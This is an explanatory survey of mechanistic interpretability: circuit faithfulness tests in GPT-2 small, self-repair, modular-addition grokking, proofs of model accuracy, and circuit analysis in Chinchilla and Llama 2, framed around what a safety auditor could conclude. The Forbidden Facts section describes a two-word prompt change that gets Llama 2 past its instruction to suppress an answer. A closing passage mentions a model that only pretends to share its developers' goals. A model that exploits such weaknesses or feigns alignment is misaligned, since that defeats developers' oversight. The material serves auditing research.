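Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. M is the whole model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the researchers mean-ablate every head outside C, replacing each head's output with its average over the unrelated-names prompts.

*Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit does the task about as well as the model:

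|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is a weak test, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, did better than the full circuit, with a gap of only 0.1.

*Completeness* is meant to catch missing parts. Suppose a model has two independent mechanisms for the same job and a circuit contains only one of them. The circuit looks faithful. But if the researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model carries on. So, for every subset K of the circuit,

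|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small,

where C∖K is the circuit without K. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets, too many to check. The researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit did well. They then used a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire logit difference. The subsets responsible mixed heads from several classes, and the paper has no explanation for them. The 13-head circuit did worse on the random and whole-class tests but about equally badly under greedy search.

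*Minimality* is meant to catch unnecessary parts. For every head v in the circuit there should be some set K of other heads for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Once K is gone, removing v as well should make a difference. Every head passed, but a small difference was enough. For two of the backup heads, it was 0.04, about 1% of the model's total.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other late heads, which had contributed little before, were now raising the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues list eight of them, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a method for finding backup heads and treats those same eight as the correct answers, so the method's score depends partly on where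 the cut-off was set.

Anyone who judged the name movers by that 5% drop alone would have wrongly dismissed them as unimportant.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks with backup parts. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation, now usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

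Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when a researcher replaces the head's output, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found that this amount varied enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Possibly 30% of it came from layer normalisation's rescaling rather than from a backup taking over. Removing a useful head tends to make the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

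### Heads that write against the answer

Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

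"Mary" is also a predicted word that has already appeared, so the head suppresses it, even though it is the right answer here. Someone who had studied only the naming task would have concluded that head 10.7 makes the model's predictions worse, but it improves them over text in general.

Copy suppression also accounts for part of self-repair. Without the name movers, the negative heads have much less of a "Mary" prediction to suppress, so they stop pushing it down. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to the names because of the name movers' output. Once that output is gone, they attend to the names and copy them.

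In both cases the later heads were already responding to the name movers before anyone removed them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this holds for self-repair generally. They adjusted an earlier component's signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much a later component contributed at each step. They propose a straight line:

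contribution = own + γλ

The term *own* is the later component's contribution when it gets no signal from the earlier one. If γ is negative, the later component always counteracts the earlier one, and ablating the earlier one just stops this. An emergency backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal was nearly gone, then rise. Most of the evidence comes from four larger models judging whether statements are true, where 68 of the 81 components tested had a reliable slope. In the naming circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the line, all with a negative γ. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single mechanism unlikely, and the three heads that did not fit leave some room for that view.

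### How the score depends on the test

The 87% faithfulness score depends partly on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored the circuit with other reasonable choices. The original paper describes connections between heads but ablates whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the specified token positions, which is closer to what the paper claims, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model does. Replacing activations with those from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and some combinations of choices took it below zero. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, report a similar spread. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the circuit scored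 0.956 with averages and 0.644 with activations from single prompts.

The score even depends on whether one averages or divides first. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that this also gives the lower score on the real data. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many prompts.

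Some of these choices have no right answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation tests only whether the circuit can select which name comes next, while zero ablation would also test whether it can determine that a name should come next. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless readers know which ablation was used.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends partly on chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates that, for GPT-2 on variants of this task, drawing a different set of 200 test prompts can move the score by about 3 to 10 percentage points, so a circuit that scores 90% may be no better than one that scores 85%.

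### Altered prompts

If the model works by ruling out repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

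The prediction was right about the direction, but the rule does not explain why the model still did so well, since crossing out both names should leave it nothing to choose. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts like these in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
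|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the full model on prompts that should have made it fail, because of the test procedure. To run the circuit alone, the researchers ablate every connection outside it, including those that carry information about the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Those heads then detect only "John" as a repeat, which makes the task easy. In the full model, they detect both names as repeats, and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between them.

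Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model uses on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" appears twice and 20 when the name appears three times. These circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The heads identified in the original study therefore apply to a wider range of prompts than those tested, but its list of connections holds only for the prompts it used.

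### Looking for the causes of failures

Two studies in 2026 examined the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran the model on 300 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were more active when it failed. The model succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts. This figure is not comparable with the 99.3% in the original study, because the first word the model wrote had to be the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues only compared the two names with each other.

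The feature most strongly associated with failure had the automatic label "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. The study's own checks contradict the explanation this label suggests, that GPT-2 small confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. Removing the feature did not help, as accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers repeated the study with new random prompts, "the keys" remained a problem in all five runs, but this feature ranked first in only one. A simple classifier also predicted failures just as well from the raw activations as from the top 100 features.

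An auditor could have found the problem with "the keys" by counting failures for each object, without examining the model's internals. The problem may also have nothing to do with choosing between names. Continuing "John gave the keys to" with "the" would count as a failure here, but not in the original study.

Zhang and colleagues used the same two-name comparison to test whether the published circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit chose the right name. Circuits found by automated search had the same weakness, reproducing only 11.4% to 41.7% of the model's errors.

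The way researchers choose a circuit probably contributes to this. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the average logit difference, and the 1% of prompts where the model fails barely affect that average. Errors also tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. But Zhang and colleagues still found a gap when they compared errors with equally close correct answers.

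They then searched for components missing from the published circuit and found 63 pairs of a head and a position to add. On a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, on which the model made 225 errors, adding these pairs raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. They could trace the cause of some errors. In one, heads outside the published circuit changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, so the model chose "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

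### What an auditor could conclude

An auditor who knew this circuit could explain with some confidence how GPT-2 small usually chooses between the names in prompts of this form. The model detects the repeated name and directs its attention away from that name. The best evidence is that reversing the signal from four heads reversed the answer. Tests of the model's outputs might have suggested that repetition matters, but they could not have shown that position matters more than the name itself, or which heads carry the signal.

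An auditor can also use that knowledge to decide where to look for failures, as the prompts with a second "Mary" show. The benefit in this case was small, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could have thought of those prompts without knowing the circuit.

The auditor could not conclude that the model has no other way of choosing a name, because the circuit failed the greedy completeness test and the paper could not explain why. The auditor also could not use the published circuit to predict rare errors. A hypothetical circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts but reproduce none of its mistakes, and the published circuit came close to this. This is a serious weakness for a safety audit, since rare mistakes are often what the auditor was hired to find.

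A larger model may not do the task the same way. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to either name.

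## A small network explained completely: modular addition and proofs from explanations

The naming circuit in GPT-2 small leaves the MLPs unexplained and misses most of the model's errors. Researchers can explain more of a small network that does only one task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out the method it had learned. Few trained networks have a more complete explanation, so this one is a good example for considering what an auditor could do with such an explanation.

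### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. When the total passes 112, it starts again from 0, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. The network reads two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. There are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them.

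The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times, so the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113. The trained network relies on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At frequency 14, each step of one is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. The network would work out 50 + 80 like this:

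1. It looks up a point for each number. Fifty steps end at 70.1°, which is the point (0.34, 0.94), and eighty steps end at 328.1°, which is (0.85, −0.53).
2. It combines the points using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62

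   The result is the point at 38.2°.
3. It scores every candidate answer c by how well the candidate's own point lines up with that result:

   score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The number 17 also sits at 38.2°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. Its neighbour 18 gets 0.71. But 25 gets 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6° add up to almost a full turn. One frequency can barely separate 17 from 25, so the network needs several.

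| Frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Score of 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Only the right answer gets the top score at every frequency. (The table weights the frequencies equally, for simplicity.)

### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's internal numbers rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs increase. They then checked each step of the proposed method. The matrix that maps MLP activations to logits should contain only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and these account for all but 0.55% of the matrix. The MLP's activity along each direction should follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and these functions explain more than 90% of its variance. The scoring formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits across every possible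 question and answer.

The ablations are even more convincing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits did serious damage, while removing any other frequency did none. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the network's loss (its prediction error) fell by 70%, so the part they had not explained was slightly hurting its predictions. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

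The abstract's claim that the algorithm was "fully" reverse engineered is slightly overstated. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the study describes the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

### Watching the mechanism form

Early in training, the network got nearly all its training questions right but did badly on questions it hadn't trained on. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The ability seems to appear suddenly if you look only at the test scores.

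Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. *Restricted loss* is the error when the logits keep only the waves at the five frequencies. It falls as the circular method starts to work. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training questions when those waves are removed. It stays low until the network begins to depend on the waves, because a network that has memorised its answers hardly uses them.

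For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circular method was replacing the memorised answers. This change was not visible in the ordinary training and test losses, which stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay (a training pressure towards smaller weights) removed what was left of the memorised answers, and test performance finally jumped.

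An auditor would want this kind of warning about a dangerous ability, but both measures depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers learned by studying the finished network. They could use the measures to trace how an ability they already understood had developed, but not to discover an unknown one. They also acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

### The clock and the pizza

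Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the "clock" and showed that networks can also learn other methods. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the clock, but a transformer with fixed attention weights, which could not vary with the input, learned a different method.

The clock method multiplies a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention makes possible. The "pizza" method avoids this multiplication by averaging the two points. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3, and the point halfway between 8 and 10 is in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on a 12-hour clock, and 3 and 9 are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the halfway point is on. The method fails for numbers on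 opposite sides of the clock, because their halfway point is always the centre. For example, 12 and 6 have the same halfway point as 1 and 7, but a different sum.

The formulas for the scores differ by one factor:

clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all its circles. The clock network's accuracy was also 100%.

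So the two networks give the same answer to every question, but their logits differ, because in a pizza network the right answer's logit depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues turned this dependence into a score between 0 and 1, where a low value suggests a pizza network. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Judging a network only by how well a formula fits its logits could easily mislead. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in the logits of an idealised pizza network, and that the pizza formula does equally well on an idealised clock network.

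Many networks use neither method. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a range of attention settings, and only 34% of them arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the study did not explain. The networks may have more in common when described more abstractly, since *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites 2025 work that brought all the known addition algorithms under one framework.

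These findings leave the explanation of the original network intact, but they show that a second network may work differently even if it was trained on the same task and scores just as well. An auditor would therefore have to check each new network, although checking a known explanation takes much less work than finding one. Yip and colleagues, for example, confirmed their account of one pizza network on another 150 transformers.

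### Many explanations of one network

The clock and the pizza explain different networks, but a single network might also have several explanations that fit equally well, which would be more troubling. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for this in an MLP that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The MLP has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough that the researchers could try every circuit.

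The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they tried to read each circuit as a series of simpler logic gates, they found an average of 536 readings per circuit that matched the neurons' activity. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

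The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These results undermine the common inference that if a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour, it must be how the network does the task. They are a weaker objection to the modular addition study. XOR has four possible inputs and a one-bit answer, so a wrong explanation can easily fit by chance. The clock explanation had to match 113 logits on each of 12,769 questions, as well as the effects of removing particular frequencies, and very few wrong explanations would fit all of that. Most explanations of language models fall between these two cases. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models,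 but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

They also discuss whether uniqueness matters. For someone who only wants to predict what a network will do, several explanations that all predict correctly are as good as one. But an auditor wants predictions about untried inputs, where the explanations may disagree, as the two possible date triggers do in the planted-vulnerability example.

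### Turning an explanation into a proof

The modular addition network is so small that an auditor can verify its accuracy without an explanation, by running all 12,769 possible inputs. An explanation becomes valuable when there are too many inputs to run. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper argues that this is a reason to trust the model on additions it has not seen, "insofar as that circuit continues to be recruited". This is a major qualification, because an auditor has no guarantee that the model will keep using the circuit.

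In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to supply such a guarantee. They turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. A separate mathematical argument shows that this bound can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are, so a wrong explanation will make the bound uselessly low but not false.

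A proof is judged by how close its lower bound comes to the network's true accuracy and by how much computation it takes to check. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation, while a bound of 0% is true of any network and needs none. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to prove a high bound with little computation.

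Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each network had one attention head and no MLP, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the network outputs the largest number.

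The network's basic structure alone greatly reduces the number of sequences the proof has to check. Take the sequence 20, 35, 50, 10. Suppose the network outputs 50 for every sequence made up of 50s, 20s and a final 10, and for every sequence made up of 50s, 35s and a final 10. Because the head's output is a weighted average over the four positions, the network must then also output 50 for the original sequence. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Proofs that need even less computation also use the attention pattern, grouping together all the numbers that are much smaller than the largest and assuming the worst case for the group.

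| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

Altogether the researchers built 102 proof strategies. Some that replaced parts of the network with simplified versions guaranteed less than 30%.

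The proof in the second row is impressive because it keeps most of the guarantee with about one four-millionth of the computation. But it is still far from what an auditor needs, since a 95.3% guarantee means the model could be wrong on up to 790,000 sequences. A random sample of a few thousand sequences would estimate average accuracy much more closely, though without certainty. Proofs would be most useful for ruling out failures too rare for a sample to catch, but that would require an extremely tight bound.

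### Why unexplained residue loosens the bound

When Wang and colleagues tested the naming circuit, they replaced everything outside it with averages. A proof must instead cover the worst case, in which the parts the explanation leaves out take whatever values would most reduce the network's performance.

Suppose 400 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.05 to a logit, some positive and some negative. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically total about 1, so a right answer with a lead of 5 is safe. But a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for all 400 errors having the same sign. They would then total 20, so the proof cannot guarantee the answer.

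Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated three of the matrices that determine attention. Each approximation was good on its own, but assuming that their errors combined in the worst way overstated the total error by orders of magnitude and made the bound useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, a proof can only show that they cancel by doing the full calculation, which it was meant to avoid.

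Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were generally tighter for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple pattern in the explanation. This supports using the bound to grade how closely an explanation matches a network.

### How far the proofs have got

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended these proofs to slightly harder networks, which combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in conflicting ways, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either explanation. Their own explanation, which draws on both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to run every input. Trying to prove a bound can therefore help researchers choose between rival explanations, although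 failing to find a proof may also mean that nobody has thought of the right argument.

Yip and colleagues used a similar approach on the MLP in pizza networks. Averaging two points gives the network the direction of half the sum, so it then has to double the angle. They found that each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and that the total area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the score the network needs. From this they derived a bound on the MLP's error without running it on every input. They aimed only for a guaranteed error smaller than the quantity the MLP computes.

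Researchers have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main obstacle to applying them to larger models. The paper studies whether crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders with features that span several layers, could provide a basis for such proofs, but it leaves the formal proof to future work. Automating the proof writing would help, but it would not reduce the unexplained residue.

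Other groups prove guarantees only for a small region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a head's attention pattern in a pretrained transformer persists under any sufficiently small change to one particular input.

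The results for sparse autoencoders are less encouraging. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a dictionary synonym and checked how many of the sentence's 20 most active features stayed in the top 20. In GPT-2, only about 11 did, averaged over layers, compared with 17 or 18 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. For one GPT-2 layer, they could prove that just two or three would survive every substitution they considered, even after retraining the autoencoder to be more robust. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word swaps. Their method treats each layer separately because current verification tools cannot handle the whole model.

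The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, no longer requires explanations of networks to be strict proofs or readable by humans. It wants algorithms that use a network's weights to estimate its behaviour more accurately than random sampling would with the same amount of computation. The explanations these algorithms use "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net", according to *Competing with sampling*. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a set of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for full understanding. The largest that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights, and they had tried and failed to understand one with 432. ARC's standard is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues applied to a network with more than 200,000 weights, because ARC wants an explanation to account for how often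 the network is right as well as how it works.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports estimates that beat sampling, but only for untrained networks with random weights. ARC hopes that similar estimates for leading models could expose, during training, a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

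## Multiple-choice answering in a 70-billion-parameter model, and attempts to automate the work

GPT-2 small and the modular addition network are tiny compared with the models people use. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, the company's 2022 language model, which has 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They found that the standard techniques could still locate the important components, but explaining what those components do was harder. The work also took a lot of labour, much of which other researchers have since tried to automate.

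### How Chinchilla picks a letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Each prompt listed four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. A model has to identify the right answer and the letter that goes with it. Lieberum and colleagues mainly studied the choice of letter, using six topics on which Chinchilla did well.

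Knowing an answer and matching it to its letter are separate skills. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give the letter, barely above chance, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answer texts. The full model scored 68% by letter. An auditor who tested the smaller model only by letter would have underestimated its knowledge, though comparing the probabilities, which is also a black-box test, was enough to reveal the mistake.

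Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the right letter's score above the average of the four letters. 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly gave that prompt's letter.

Some of the 32 heads attended mainly to the right letter, and the researchers called these "correct letter" heads. Others attended about equally to all four letters, always to the same letter, or to the last few tokens of the prompt.

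The correct letter heads attend to the label, not to the text of the answer. A label comes before its answer, and heads cannot read from later positions, so the activations at "C" contain no information about the text of answer C. The model therefore probably works out the right answer elsewhere and uses these heads to look up its letter. This account fits a head in layer 24 that attends to the text of the right answer and moves information to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it.

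The researchers could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions mattered much less when patched one at a time.

### Second in the list, or the letter B?

A head attends to a label when its query matches the label's key. The researchers split each query and key into an average and a deviation from that average:

query · key = (average query + query deviation) · (average key + key deviation)

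The head could identify the right label only from the product of the two deviations. The researchers could compress the deviations to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. In those dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D are near the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer.

Three dimensions are unsurprising for four labels, because any four points fit in a three-dimensional space. The compression does not show what each corner represents. The second corner might represent "the letter B" or "the second item in a list", and ordinary questions cannot distinguish these because the second item is labelled B.

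Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts to test whether the heads use a label's position or the letter itself. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. The compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's loss when the labels were random capitals such as O, E, B and P. When the labels were the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use both a label's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

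The team also tried to write the heads' method as a few lines of code that number the labels, find the right answer's number, and copy the label with that number. They acknowledged that this was only a first approximation, and that the details it omits probably matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

An auditor could discover the trouble with digits by testing the model with them. Looking inside the model gave a hint about the cause. The heads paid almost no attention to the digits, although the information they would have copied seemed intact. The study did not explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is right. That explanation would matter more to an auditor who suspected a model of hiding knowledge.

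### Llama 2 and the forbidden word

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that found the naming circuit, studied a task that sounds even simpler. They told Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta, to answer truthfully but never use a particular word, then gave it sentences to complete, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Forbidding the right answer reduced the model's odds of giving it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong answer.

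A programmer could write this rule in one line, but the researchers needed 35 of the model's 1,057 components to reproduce the full effect. They needed 36 in the 13-billion-weight version and 34 in the 70-billion-weight version, so the number did not grow with model size. These figures count only components that act directly on the answer, not any earlier components that determine what those suppress.

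Of the 35 components, 28 were attention heads, and these did not all work the same way. The most important head gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another in the top dozen gave it 0.04%. One head outside the 35 attended to the word more than that second head did, and also suppressed what it attended to more strongly. After "a moderate amount of effort", the team could not fully explain what determined where even one suppressing head attended.

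They concluded that some major goals of interpretability may be very difficult or impossible to achieve. If a model uses dozens of dissimilar rules of thumb for a task with a trivial solution, its harder behaviours may have no short and accurate description. They said such behaviour might be "computationally irreducible", Stephen Wolfram's term for systems that nobody can predict any faster than by running them.

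One team's failure to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists. Wang, Wang and colleagues offered two other explanations. The model may be bad at the task, in which case stronger models could have tidier mechanisms. Or heads and MLPs may be the wrong units, so that the analysis resembles translating a program into a language it was not written in. Whether a short description exists also depends on what it has to cover. "The model avoids the forbidden word" is short and usually right, but the exceptions may have no short description.

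Even so, a partial description helped the team find an exception. They noticed that one suppressing head tended to attend to "California" even when a different word was forbidden. So they forbade "floor" and changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California". The probability of the right answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the output of only the most important suppressing head made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3%. The attack also worked on the 13-billion-weight model. The team found no equivalent for the largest model, but did not search hard.

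Few testers would have thought to add those two words. An auditor can therefore find a failure with only a partial explanation, but cannot use that explanation to rule out others.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Lieberum and colleagues called their manual work "very labor intensive" and urged others to automate it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had already divided the work into stages. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it. They decide which units to study, remove the connections that don't matter, and then work out what the remaining parts do. The paper's ACDC algorithm automates the removal of connections:

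1. Start at the output with every connection in place.
2. Replace what one connection carries with its activation from a contrasting prompt.
3. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, remove that connection permanently.
4. Repeat for the next connection, working back to the input.

The researchers tested ACDC on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and human researchers had already identified all 68. It was less reliable on the naming task, where it missed the heads that lower the right name's score unless the threshold was very small. Its results also depended heavily on the settings.

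ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Chinchilla's heads and MLPs form more than 13 million pairs, so this soon becomes impractical. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects instead, using the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = (contrasting activation − original activation) · gradient

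Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimates for every connection at once. The estimates are crude because the gradient measures only the effect of a small change from the original activation. Suppose moving an activation a fraction t of the way to its contrasting value changes the score by 2t − t². The slope at t = 0 is 2, so the estimated effect of moving it all the way is 2, but the true effect is 1.

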